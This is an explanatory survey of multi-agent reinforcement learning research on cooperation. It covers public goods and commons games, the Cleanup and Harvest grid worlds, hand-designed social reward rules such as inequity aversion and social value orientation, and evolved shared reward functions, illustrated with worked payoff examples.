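# Learning shared reward functions for cooperation in public goods and commons games

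## Public goods, commons and agents that learn from reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. When several agents learn side by side, each from its own reward, the group often earns less than it could. The agents may all fail to contribute to something they all use, or they may take so much from a shared stock that it collapses. Economists call a situation a social dilemma when each agent gains by acting selfishly but all are better off if all cooperate. One remedy is to change the reward the agents learn from. Researchers at first wrote the new reward rule by hand, and since the late 2010s they have also used a second learning process to search for it.

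### Giving and taking

The standard model of a public good is the linear public goods game. Each of $n$ players holds one token and chooses a contribution $c_i$ between 0 and 1. The experimenter multiplies all contributions by a factor $r$ and splits the result equally among the players, including those who paid nothing. Player $i$ ends with

$$\pi_i = 1 - c_i + \frac{r}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j .$$

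The game is a dilemma when $1 < r < n$, the range that Mintz and Fu (2024) give for the classical case in *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas*. Each contributed token then increases the group's total payoff, because $r > 1$, but returns less than one token to the giver, because $r < n$.

In a public goods game with five players and a multiplication factor of 3, one contributed token becomes three, and each player receives 0.6 of a token. The contributor has a net loss of 0.4 tokens, while the group has a net gain of 2.

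| Players who give | Each giver ends with | Each non-giver ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 3 | – |

A player earns 0.4 more by keeping its token, whatever the other four do. Yet each player ends up with 3 if all five give their tokens and only 1 if all five keep them. Free-riding means benefiting from a public good without contributing to it. The bottom right of the table shows the payoff for a player who free-rides while the other four give, which is 3.4.

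In a commons game, players harm the group by taking too much from a shared resource. Fisheries, pastures and groundwater renew themselves at a rate that depends on how much remains. If someone in a group of five picks an apple too early, the group might lose three later apples that it would have shared equally. The picker gains 1 apple and loses 0.6, coming out 0.4 ahead, while the group as a whole is 2 apples worse off. The arithmetic is the same as in the token example, but cooperating here means holding back instead of doing a chore. The damage also comes later and can be permanent, because a stock that has fallen to zero does not recover even if everyone starts taking less.

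### Cleanup and Harvest

People who share a river act repeatedly, see only part of what happens, and can cooperate to varying degrees. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced the sequential social dilemma to model such situations. It is a social dilemma played out over many steps in a simulated world, where "cooperate" and "defect" describe whole patterns of behaviour. Two such worlds, Cleanup and Harvest, became standard tests.

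In both games, agents walk around a grid and earn +1 for each apple they collect. In the versions used in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), five agents play each 1,000-step episode, and each agent sees only a 15-by-15 window around itself.

Cleanup is a public goods game in which agents eat apples that grow in a field. As waste builds up in a river elsewhere on the map, the apples grow more slowly, and past a critical level they stop growing. An agent can clean the river, but cleaning earns no reward and keeps it away from the field where the others are eating. Every episode starts with no apples growing, so no agent can eat until at least one has cleaned.

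Harvest is a commons game in which apples regrow only near other apples. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) uses a rule of this kind. At each step, an empty spot has a 10% chance of regrowing its apple if more than four apples lie within two squares, 5% if there are three or four, 1% if there are one or two, and 0% if there are none. A picked apple therefore takes ten steps on average to regrow in a full patch and a hundred next to the last remaining apple, while a stripped patch stays bare until the episode ends.

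Agents can also fire a beam at one another. In the games of Wang and colleagues, the shooter loses 1 point and the target loses 50. In the commons game of Perolat and colleagues, a hit deducts no points but removes the target from play for 25 steps.

Researchers can't read the payoffs of such a world from its rules, so they test whether it is a dilemma. They train some policies that cooperate and some that defect, mix them in every proportion, and record what each kind earns. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) list the conditions for a dilemma in *SocialJax*, a suite of fast versions of these games. Players must earn more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects (3 against 1 in the table), and more than a lone cooperator earns among defectors (3 against 0.6). Defecting must also earn more than cooperating either when few others cooperate, which they call fear, or when many do, which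 they call greed. The five-player game has both, since a defector earns 1 against a cooperator's 0.6 when nobody else cooperates, and 3.4 against 3 when everybody else does.

The grid worlds Cleanup and Harvest also pass the test for a social dilemma. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, confirmed this for seven-player versions of both, and *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) found the dilemma in Cleanup for human players too. For Harvest with two agents, *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) measured about 0.3 reward per step for each agent when both hold back, and about 0.06 when both strip the map and stun each other. Willis and colleagues also tried a third game, in which agents pick mushrooms that reward either themselves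 or others. It was designed as a dilemma but failed the test, because the group earned the most reward when one of its five members defected.

### How the agents learn

Formally, these worlds are partially observable Markov games. At each step the world is in some state. Every agent observes a part of that state and picks an action, and the joint actions, together with chance, determine the next state and each agent's reward. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which an agent picks actions from what it observes. Its return is the total reward it collects in one episode, $R_i = \sum_t r_i^t$. Learning algorithms usually maximise a discounted version,

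$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_i^{t}\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Leibo, Perolat, Wang and their colleagues all used 0.99 as their standard value. At that setting an apple a hundred steps away counts for 0.37 of an apple now. At 0.9 it counts for almost nothing.

Q-learning, one common algorithm, estimates the return from each action and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate, with some random exploration. Policy-gradient methods, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), raise the probability of actions that were followed by better results than expected. An independent learner applies such an algorithm only to its own experience and treats the other agents as part of its environment, which keeps changing because they are learning too.

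The reward an agent gets from the game itself is called the extrinsic reward, $r_i^{E}$. Researchers can add an intrinsic reward, $u_i$, during training, so that agent $i$ learns from the sum $r_i = r_i^{E} + u_i$. In Wang and colleagues' work, $u_i$ depends on how much reward each player has recently received or expects soon. Adding $u_i$ changes only the reward used for learning, not the apples or the river in the game.

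### Measuring how a group does

For a single agent the return is a sufficient score. For groups Perolat and colleagues proposed several measures, and three of them recur throughout the later work. With $N$ agents and episodes of $T$ steps:

$$\text{efficiency: } U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_i R_i}{T}\right]$$

$$\text{equality: } E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R_i - R_j|}{2N\sum_i R_i}$$

$$\text{sustainability: } S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_i t_i\right]$$

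Here $t_i$ is the average time step at which agent $i$ collects positive reward. Efficiency is the group's total reward per step, though many papers report the total per episode. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality. Sustainability is high when agents are still collecting late in the episode. Harvesting at an even pace scores about 500 if it lasts 1,000 steps, and about 100 if it exhausts the map by step 200.

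A high equality score does not necessarily mean that agents cooperated. In the five-player game, equality is exactly 1 both when everyone gives and when nobody does, but 0.94 when four agents give and one free-rides. Likewise, in Harvest, *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) recorded high equality for every method tested, including those that left almost no apples on the map. High efficiency can hide inequality. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) found that the most productive groups often left one agent with almost nothing, so they also report the lowest return in the group. Sustainability is useful in fewer games, and Wang and colleagues did not plot it for Cleanup because they considered it meaningless there.

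### What self-interested learners do

The first experiments linked conflict to scarcity. Leibo and colleagues trained two Q-learning agents for 40 million steps in Gathering, a game in which players collect apples and can shoot each other with beams. The agents mostly left each other alone when apples grew back quickly, but they learned to shoot when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for a long time.

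Perolat and colleagues then followed a commons game through training. A lone agent learned to harvest sustainably, as one would expect of an owner who bears all the harm from overuse. Groups went through three phases. For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents were clumsy, apples stayed plentiful, and efficiency was near its peak. Then the agents became good at finding apples, and stocks ran out about halfway through each episode. At the low point, the group collected less than half what it had collected when acting at random. After about episode 1,500, both efficiency and sustainability recovered.

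Returns recovered because the agents had learned to shoot one another while competing for apples. Some were always in time-out, so fewer were harvesting, an effect that looks like cooperation on a chart of returns. With the beam disabled, the learned policies were much less sustainable. In another run, only one of the twelve agents had the beam. It drove the others out of a territory and harvested there without exhausting it, while the rest of the map was depleted. *Gossip Agents* (2026) also interprets the earlier finding as evidence that sustainability in Harvest comes from excluding competitors rather than from voluntary restraint.

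Wang and colleagues measured how well agents learn from extrinsic reward alone in five-player Cleanup and Harvest. Total reward per episode settled at about 0 in Cleanup and about 400 in Harvest, the amount a group collects when everyone grabs apples as fast as possible.

The zero in Cleanup probably combines a failure of exploration with a failure of incentives. An agent that has never seen cleaning lead to apples has no reason to clean, whatever its incentives. Willis and colleagues, who call exploration in Cleanup particularly hard, removed this obstacle by starting from a policy that could already clean and harvest. Their self-interested agents then did earn apples. In one recording, three of the seven agents clean at the start, leave the river when the first apples appear, and return only when apples have stopped growing. The incentive alone therefore explains under-provision but not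 a complete lack of provision.

In Harvest, the same researchers added players one at a time. Groups of two to four players sustained good outcomes in all five training runs, but performance collapsed with five or more players. An agent that takes an extra apple keeps the whole apple and bears only its share of the lost regrowth, and that share shrinks as the group grows.

Newer learners have not solved the problem. Mohamed and colleagues still start from the failure of independent learners in both games. Frontier language models do somewhat better, but *OpenSocialJax* (2026), which showed each model only its own rewards, reports that none fully resolved either kind of dilemma. One agent in its Cleanup-like game wrote, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

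### When patience is enough

Selfish learners do sometimes cooperate with their rewards left exactly as they are. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, worked out when. In the one-shot public goods game the answer is never: defection is the only stable outcome. They then let the multiplier depend on the state of the world, $r_A$ in a prosperous state and a lower $r_B$ in a degraded one. After each round in the prosperous state, the chance of sliding into the degraded one equals the fraction of players who gave nothing. The way back requires that all give. Giving in both states is then stable if

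$$n < r_A + \gamma\,(r_A - r_B),$$

provided that $\gamma(r_A - r_B)$ is at least 1.

The condition comes from comparing what an agent gains and loses by keeping its token when the world is prosperous and everyone else gives. The agent gains $1 - r_A/n$ at once, but the next round becomes degraded with probability $1/n$. It would earn $r_A - r_B$ less in a degraded round, so its expected discounted loss is $\gamma(r_A - r_B)/n$. Giving is the better choice when this loss exceeds the gain, and multiplying both sides by $n$ yields the condition. The proviso ensures that giving is also the better choice in the degraded state.

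With five players, $r_A = 4$ and $r_B = 1.5$, keeping the token gains 0.2 and brings an expected loss of $0.5\gamma$, so contributing is better for any discount factor above 0.4. With $r_A = 3$, the multiplier of the running example, no discount factor is high enough, because keeping the token gains 0.4 and the expected loss is always smaller than that when $r_B$ exceeds 1, as it must. The condition is harder to meet in larger groups, which is consistent with the collapse of the larger groups in Harvest, though Harvest is a much richer game.

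Stability also does not guarantee that agents will start cooperating. Agents that already give will keep giving, but universal defection is stable too. The learners in Geng and colleagues' study escape it because small samples of experience add randomness to their learning.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) concludes that the discount factor in the configuration file determines whether cooperation is an equilibrium, so a reported cooperation rate reflects such settings at least as much as the learning algorithm. The evidence is mixed on whether a higher discount factor helps or hurts cooperation. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) cites work in which raising it enlarged clusters of cooperators until everyone cooperated. Leibo and colleagues found the opposite in both of their games, where agents that discounted the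 future less defected more. Their explanation for Gathering resolves most of the disagreement. Shooting a rival in that game brings no immediate reward but more apples later, so agents that value the future more have more reason to shoot. A higher discount factor favours actions whose rewards come later, and in the model of Geng and colleagues that action is giving.

Some observed cooperation is unrelated to incentives. Mintz and Fu ran five Q-learners in a game where each contribution returned 90% of its value to the contributor, so contributing always led to a small loss. With a high learning rate and a low discount factor, the agents still contributed 85% of the time. An experiment that shows cooperation under a new reward therefore needs a comparison group trained on the old reward.

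### Team rewards and shared reward functions

If private rewards cause the problem, the obvious fix is to give every agent the same reward, either the group's total payoff or its average. In theory, this team reward removes the dilemma. In the five-player game, each contributed token raises the average payoff by 0.4, so an agent that learns from the average does best by contributing.

Sharing the reward moves the difficulty from incentives to learning. Under its own reward, an agent in Harvest receives +1 when it eats an apple. Under a team average with five agents, it receives +0.2 whenever anyone eats one, whatever it was doing itself. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, describe this as the credit assignment problem, because an agent cannot tell from a single number whose action earned the reward. The problem gets worse as the group grows,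 and *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) gives it as the reason fully cooperative learning is hard to scale to many agents.

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, described "lazy agents", which stop contributing while a teammate earns the reward for both. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), this happens because once one agent has learned something useful, a second agent that experiments tends to get in its way. The common reward drops, so the second agent learns to do nothing. Sunehag and colleagues countered this by training a network to split the team's expected return into a part for each agent.

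Willis and colleagues found that in Harvest, seven agents trained on what was in effect a team reward collected less together than a single trained agent did alone. All seven would have been better off if one had harvested using the single-agent policy while the other six stood in a corner. The team reward had ended the tragedy of the commons, but the agents still had most of the coordination left to learn.

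A shared reward function is one rule that computes every agent's reward. It is a broader idea than a team reward because the agents may receive different amounts. If each of the five players learns from its own payoff plus the average payoff of the other four, giving a token lowers the first term by 0.4 and raises the second by 0.6, so giving increases the player's reward by 0.2. Yet with four givers and one free-rider, the rule assigns 5.8 to the free-rider and 5.05 to each giver. The rewards still reflect differences between the agents' own payoffs, which a team reward removes.

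In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) took their rule for intrinsic reward from behavioural economics and penalised agents when rewards were unequal. Wang and colleagues evolved a rule in the form of a small neural network that computes the intrinsic reward for all five players.

Learning a reward function in this way takes two nested loops. In the fast inner loop, policies learn by ordinary reinforcement learning from their current reward function. In the slow outer loop, a second process changes the reward function based on how well the group did, and the policies then learn from the new one. The outer loop has to measure the group's performance by extrinsic reward, which is the number of apples actually collected. If it used the learned reward instead, the highest-scoring reward function would be one that gives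 every agent a large constant reward for standing still.

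## Rewards set by hand to make agents care about each other

Long before anyone trained agents in Cleanup or Harvest, economists and psychologists had formulas for how people weigh their own gains against those of others. Reinforcement learning researchers borrowed several of them as intrinsic rewards. The best known is for inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes, and was published by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt in 1999. Their formula accounts for behaviour that self-interest does not predict, such as giving part of one's money to a stranger in an experiment.

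### Penalties for being ahead and for being behind

Hughes and colleagues adapted the formula to games played over many steps. In a group of $N$ agents, agent $i$ learns from

$$r_i^t = r_i^{E,t} - \alpha B_i^t - \beta A_i^t,$$

where

$$B_i^t = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j:\; e_j^t > e_i^t} \left(e_j^t - e_i^t\right), \qquad A_i^t = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j:\; e_j^t < e_i^t} \left(e_i^t - e_j^t\right).$$

The first term is the extrinsic reward. $B_i^t$ measures how far the agent is behind others and $A_i^t$ how far it is ahead of them, each averaged over all its co-players. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ turn these gaps into penalties for being behind and ahead, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy and guilt. They got their strongest results with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$.

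The quantity $e_j^t$ stands for agent $j$'s recent earnings. Agents eat apples at different moments, so a comparison of single steps would make whoever had just eaten look rich and everyone else poor. The formula therefore compares running totals that fade with time:

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^{E,t}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\lambda$ is a second number between 0 and 1. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, use 0.99 and 0.9. With those values, an apple counts for 0.89 one step after an agent eats it, and for about a third after ten steps.

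Suppose one agent in a group of five has recent earnings of 6, and the other four have 4, 3, 1 and 0. It leads them by 2, 3, 5 and 6, an average of 4, so its penalty is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. It then learns from a reward of 0.8 instead of 1 if it has just eaten an apple, and from −0.2 if it has done nothing. Trailing is weighted by 5 instead of 0.05, so the poorest agent, which trails the others by 3.5 on average, has a penalty of 5 × 3.5 = 17.5 in a single step.

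The small penalty of 0.2 adds up because it applies to the leader at every step for as long as the lead lasts. With the fading rate above, an apple eaten by an agent that is ahead of everyone brings penalties of about 0.46 in total, which cuts the apple's value to 0.54. Each apple that a trailing co-player eats reduces the leader's penalties by about 0.11. A leader in Cleanup therefore has some reason to clean, because the apples that grow let the others catch up.

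In the five-player public goods game, the penalty for being ahead can encourage giving, while the penalty for being behind discourages it. A player who keeps its token gains 0.4 and ends up 1 ahead of every player who gave. If $k$ of the other four give, the penalty for being ahead is $\beta k/4$, so giving is the better choice once $\beta k$ exceeds 1.6. At $\beta = 1$, two other givers are enough. If nobody else gives, no value of $\beta$ is enough, because a player who also keeps its token is ahead of no one. The penalty for being behind makes giving even less attractive, since a giver falls 1 behind every free-rider. This penalty can support cooperation only where agents have some way to act against those who are ahead.

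Agents in Cleanup and Harvest can fine each other with a beam. If the poorest agent in the example fines the leader, it loses 1 point, the leader loses 50, and the poorest agent's penalty for being behind drops from 17.5 to 13.75.

### Which penalty helped in which game

Hughes and colleagues first tried the penalties in small two-player games modelled on laboratory experiments. Agents penalised for being ahead pressed a button that gave away their own apples. Agents penalised for being behind pressed one that removed a richer player's apples, although they gained none themselves. Purely selfish agents had no reason to press either button.

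In five-player Cleanup, when all five agents had the penalty for being ahead, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group collected far more than selfish learners did. The penalty for being behind did not increase cooperation.

The ranking was reversed in Harvest. When all five agents had the penalty for being ahead, the group ate slightly more apples and kept eating them slightly later into the episode. The penalty for being behind helped much more, even when only one of the five agents had it. That agent fined the others when they took too much, and they learned to hold back. Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference between the games to what agents have to learn, which is to take an action in Cleanup and to refrain from one in Harvest.

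The group lost a large part of its extra harvest to the fines used for policing, because each hit takes 51 points from the group, the value of 51 apples. Cleanup groups had no such losses, but most of their members had to have the penalty for being ahead. A selfish agent among them can eat the apples the others provide, so Hughes and colleagues call their agents "quite exploitable".

Hughes and colleagues also tested why the penalties work. A penalty for inequality comes as soon as one agent pulls ahead, while the damage from overharvesting comes later. When the researchers delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared in both games. This suggests that the penalties help largely because they give agents an early signal of damage that the agents would otherwise have to connect with actions far in the past.

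### Less favourable results since

Mohamed and colleagues retested these agents in 2026, with weights tuned for each game. In five-player Cleanup, a strong penalty for being ahead made the agents stop eating, so the tuned penalty was weak. The researchers say the agents stopped because recent earnings are a poor guide to who is well off. An agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner.

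They also tried a correction that adds each agent's expected future reward to its recent rewards, and combined it with estimates of the others' rewards instead of the true ones. Each of the five agents then did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. But when the agents could see only a 15-by-15 window, the same correction made cooperation collapse.

In seven-player Harvest, the inequity-averse group ended with a total of −1,935 per episode. Its members either almost stopped harvesting or fined one another. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier success in Harvest, though the two studies differ in group size, map, learning algorithm and how much the agents see. The number of enforcers may also matter. A single agent that fines overharvesters can restrain them, but seven agents that all dislike earning less than the others have reasons to fine each other.

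*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) likewise reports poor results for inequity aversion in four-player versions of both games.

The formula also assumes that agents who behave alike earn alike. Demir and colleagues broke this assumption in a ten-player Harvest where five agents earned 0.5 per apple and the other five earned 1.5. The low earners fell behind however they behaved, and the penalty for being behind was so heavy that they stopped moving. The high earners took the remaining apples. To fix this, Demir and colleagues rescaled each agent's recent earnings so that 0 was its lowest value so far and 1 its highest. They also gave each type of agent its own multiplier for the penalties, and let agents pass on what they knew of others' earnings instead of observing everyone. With all three changes, both types harvested actively and fired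 at each other less.

### A weight on other agents' rewards

A simpler rule adds part of the other agents' reward to an agent's own. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, define it for two players as

$$U_i = (1-p)\,R_i + p\,R_j .$$

An agent with $p = 0$ is selfish, and one with $p = 0.5$ values both rewards equally. With more than two players, the average reward of the others can replace $R_j$. In the five-player public goods game, giving a token then changes a player's reward by $-0.4(1-p) + 0.6p = p - 0.4$. Any weight above 0.4 therefore makes giving worthwhile even if nobody else gives, whereas the penalty for being ahead cannot start cooperation in a group of free-riders.

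Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the rule on a different problem, the Stag Hunt. Two players who hunt together catch a stag and earn 2 each, a player who forages earns 1 whatever the other does, and a player who hunts alone gets hurt. Hunting is already the best reply to a partner who hunts, so the difficulty is trusting the partner to hunt. They proved that a higher $p$ in either player widens the range of starting beliefs from which both learn to hunt. In their simulations, making one agent in a pair prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial.

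Making agents prosocial had less effect in larger groups. When five players all hunted with one another, a single prosocial agent had little influence. In another five-player game, where the lowest effort in the group limits everyone's payoff, even five prosocial agents coordinated poorly. Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma.

Mohamed and colleagues' results in Cleanup show that the work can be divided very unevenly even when all agents follow the rule. Five agents that valued the others' average earnings collected about 1,530 apples per episode, the highest total in that comparison. The two poorest did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. If an agent gives enough weight to others' reward, it can score well on its own reward function while spending the whole episode cleaning and collecting no apples.

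### Social value orientation

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for the split between own and others' gains that a person prefers. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, express this split as an angle. If agent $i$ earns $r_i$ and the others earn $\bar r_{-i}$ on average, the observed angle is

$$\theta = \arctan\!\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right),$$

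and the agent learns from $r_i - w\,|\theta^{\text{target}} - \theta|$. A target of 0° means that the agent wants everything for itself, 45° that it wants an equal split, and 90° that it wants everything to go to others. The leader in the earlier example has 6 while the others average 2, which gives an angle of about 18°. With a target of 45° it pays a penalty for the missing 27°.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode. In some populations all agents had the same target, while in others the targets varied around an average, with a standard deviation between about 6° and 11°. The agents played Cleanup and a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches.

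| Population | Harvest: total reward | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

A preference for equal splits barely helped in Cleanup, where a group in which nobody cleans is already equal. Uniform altruists did better, but a few of them collected most of the reward while the rest served the group. Mixed populations with an average target of 75° earned over three times as much as the altruists in Cleanup and shared it far more evenly. In Harvest they earned less than the altruists but again shared the reward more evenly. In the mixed populations that McKee and colleagues examined closely, agents with higher targets cleaned more and were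 more likely to leave the last apple in a patch.

McKee and colleagues credit diversity for these results, but their design only partly supports this. They trained no uniform population at 75°, so the gain over the altruists could come from the lower average as well as the mixing. Mixing made little difference at 45°, the only average at which they trained both uniform and mixed populations. In Harvest, a wider spread of targets went with higher median returns when the average was high, but they found no such pattern in Cleanup.

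### Altruism with fairness, and the worst-off agent

A weight on others' rewards can leave one agent with nothing, and an aversion to inequality is satisfied when everyone has nothing. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* combines the two motives. The paper appeared in July 2026 but carries the header of a 2022 conference, and the methods it compares are of that age. For two agents its reward is

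$$u = \left(a\,R_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho} + (1-a)\,R_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},$$

where $a$ is the weight on the agent's own return and $\rho$ sets the concern for fairness. At $\rho = 1$ the formula is an ordinary weighted sum. As $\rho$ falls, the smaller of the two returns counts for more.

The paper uses $a = 0.3$, which makes an agent care more about its partner than about itself. With eight apples to divide and $\rho = 1$, such an agent values an equal split at 4 and giving everything away at 5.6, so it prefers to give everything away. With $\rho = 0.2$, an equal split is still worth 4, but giving everything away is worth about 1.3. The formula uses the returns that follow an action instead of recent earnings, so it does not treat an agent as poor merely because it is cleaning.

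In two-player Cleanup, with a cleaning beam that failed half the time, both agents cleaned in nine of ten training runs under the new rule. Both cleaned in two runs with inequity aversion and in none with selfish or team rewards. Pairs trained with the new rule earned about twice the total reward of the inequity-averse pairs. In Harvest, agents earned 0.72 per step with the new rule and 0.43 with inequity aversion, but each method was run with only one random seed. Fairness contributed little to that result. In five-player Harvest, changing $\rho$ from 1 to −1 made no significant difference, and even setting it to −10 only partly prevented overharvesting.

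As $\rho$ approaches $-\infty$, only the smallest return counts. *Incentivising cooperation by judging a group's performance by its weakest member* (Schossau, Shirmohammadi and Hintze, 2025) applies this rule by giving every agent the score of whichever agent collected least. Four agents gathered food on a grid and could hand it to one another. When groups of identical agents evolved under this rule, they collected about as much food in total as groups rewarded for their average, and the shares were nearly equal. With Q-learning, the rule also gave the most even shares of the rules compared. A single policy controlling all four agents did better than four separate learners.

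Their foraging task is not a social dilemma, since agents can collect food without cooperating. In the five-player public goods game, an additional giver would raise the lowest payoff by 0.6 as long as at least one other player gives. If nobody else gives, the first giver lowers it from 1 to 0.6, and everyone's reward drops with it. The rule can therefore sustain existing cooperation, but it gives selfish agents no reason to start cooperating.

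### Finding the weights

All of these rules contain numbers that researchers find by trial and error, and the best numbers differ between games. McKee and colleagues needed $w = 0.2$ in Harvest and 0.1 in Cleanup. The fairness coefficient $\rho$ was 0.6 in Harvest and 0.2 in Cleanup. For inequity aversion, Demir and colleagues settled on $\alpha = 3$ in Harvest but 0.05 in Coins, a two-player game in which taking a coin of the other player's colour makes that player lose points. Their remedy for unequal agents added multipliers for each type of agent, which are also set by hand.

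The search takes many training runs. To compare their reward rules in five-player Cleanup, Mohamed and colleagues tried 108 settings with three training runs each, and they searched again for groups of three and seven. The rules they selected also depended on the score they used. Total reward alone favoured rules that left some agents with little, while a score that also counted how evenly the agents shared the reward favoured different rules.

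A manual search can only adjust the numbers in an existing formula. If the formula compares recent earnings, no choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ will make it reflect apples that are about to grow. Hughes and colleagues left open whether evolution could produce inequity aversion in learning agents, and McKee and colleagues suggested evolutionary methods for finding the best mix of orientations. Wang and colleagues replaced the formula itself with their evolved network.

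## Evolving one reward function for the whole group

The idea of searching for a reward function began with single agents. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, distinguished the reward an agent learns from and the score by which its designers judge it. They call the score fitness, and they define the best reward function as the one that leads to the highest expected fitness:

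$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\big[F(h_{r,E})\big].$$

Here $E$ is an environment the agent may have to live in, $h_{r,E}$ is the history of its life there when it learns from reward function $r$, and $F$ converts that history into a number. In both experiments, other rewards did better than fitness itself, which one might expect to be the best reward.

### Rewards found by search

The first experiment put an agent on a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. These corners changed from one lifetime to the next. The agent gained 1 point of fitness for each step on which it was not hungry. Drinking added no fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty, and after it drank, thirst returned with a 10% chance at each step. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a value to every combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.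 They ran Q-learning agents with each function for lifetimes of 75,000 steps.

Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst. Under the best reward function overall, a hungry agent received −0.05 per step if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not, a thirst penalty of 0.04. Some other reward functions rewarded agents so much for not being thirsty that they ate too rarely.

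Given unlimited time, a Q-learning agent would learn from food rewards alone that it needs water. The thirst penalty lets it learn this faster. Because water is useful in every environment, the reward function can encode its value, and the agent only has to learn where the water is. Hughes and colleagues explained the benefit of inequity penalties in much the same way.

In the second experiment, food appeared inside closed boxes. In one version, it appeared only during the second half of an agent's 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions rewarded opening a box. Agents with this reward function practised on empty boxes for 10,000 steps, so they could eat as soon as the food arrived.

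Later studies have used no explicit fitness score. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), simulated agents inherit a mutated copy of a parent's reward function, learn from it during their lives, and die of age or hunger. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) uses a single population whose members all share one policy. Each creature inherits coefficients from its mother that set how rewarding it is to eat, reproduce or collect various items. When a creature gives birth, the algorithm compares the reward the mother has collected from each source with the amount expected at her age. The newborn gets a slightly higher coefficient for a source if the mother collected more than expected, and a slightly lower one if she collected less. The mothers with the most offspring spread their coefficients most widely.

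Bailey tested the scheme with coins, which were useless to the creatures but initially earned a reward of 0.3 each. The supply of coins rose steadily from 10 every ten seconds to more than 100. With fixed coefficients, every population died out because the creatures spent their time on coins instead of eating and reproducing. Continued learning only delayed the collapse. With inherited coefficients, 10 of 12 populations survived a fast rise in supply and 8 of 10 survived a slower one, and the coefficient for coins fell to 0.03 or 0.04. The scheme was less reliable when the creatures' bodies also evolved. All 12 populations then died out under the fast rise, though 9 of 12 survived the slower one.

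Bailey's coins do not pose a social dilemma, because a creature that loses interest in them is itself better off. In Cleanup, by contrast, an agent that comes to value cleaning has less time to eat, while its neighbours eat more. Selection by individual success would therefore tend to remove the preference for cleaning.

### Copying and changing networks during training

Singh and colleagues could try every reward function in their list. Wang and colleagues' reward rule has fourteen adjustable numbers, so trying ten values for each would mean testing a hundred trillion combinations. Wang and colleagues instead used population-based training, a search method that takes less computation. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues introduced it in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) to tune the settings of a learning algorithm.

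Population-based training runs many networks in parallel, each with its own settings, such as how large a step it takes at each update. After a network has trained for a while, the algorithm compares its score with the others'. If the score is poor, the algorithm replaces the network's weights and settings with copies of a better network's. It then changes the copied settings at random and continues training without starting over.

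The networks do not have to train on the score itself. The paper illustrates this with two numbers, $x$ and $y$, that both start at 0.9, and a true score of $1.2 - (x^2 + y^2)$. One training process can shrink only $x$ and the other only $y$, so each alone stops at a score of about 0.4. If one process copies the other's progress and its settings then change so that it also shrinks the remaining number, it can approach the maximum of 1.2. For evolved rewards, the reward function replaces the settings and fitness replaces the true score.

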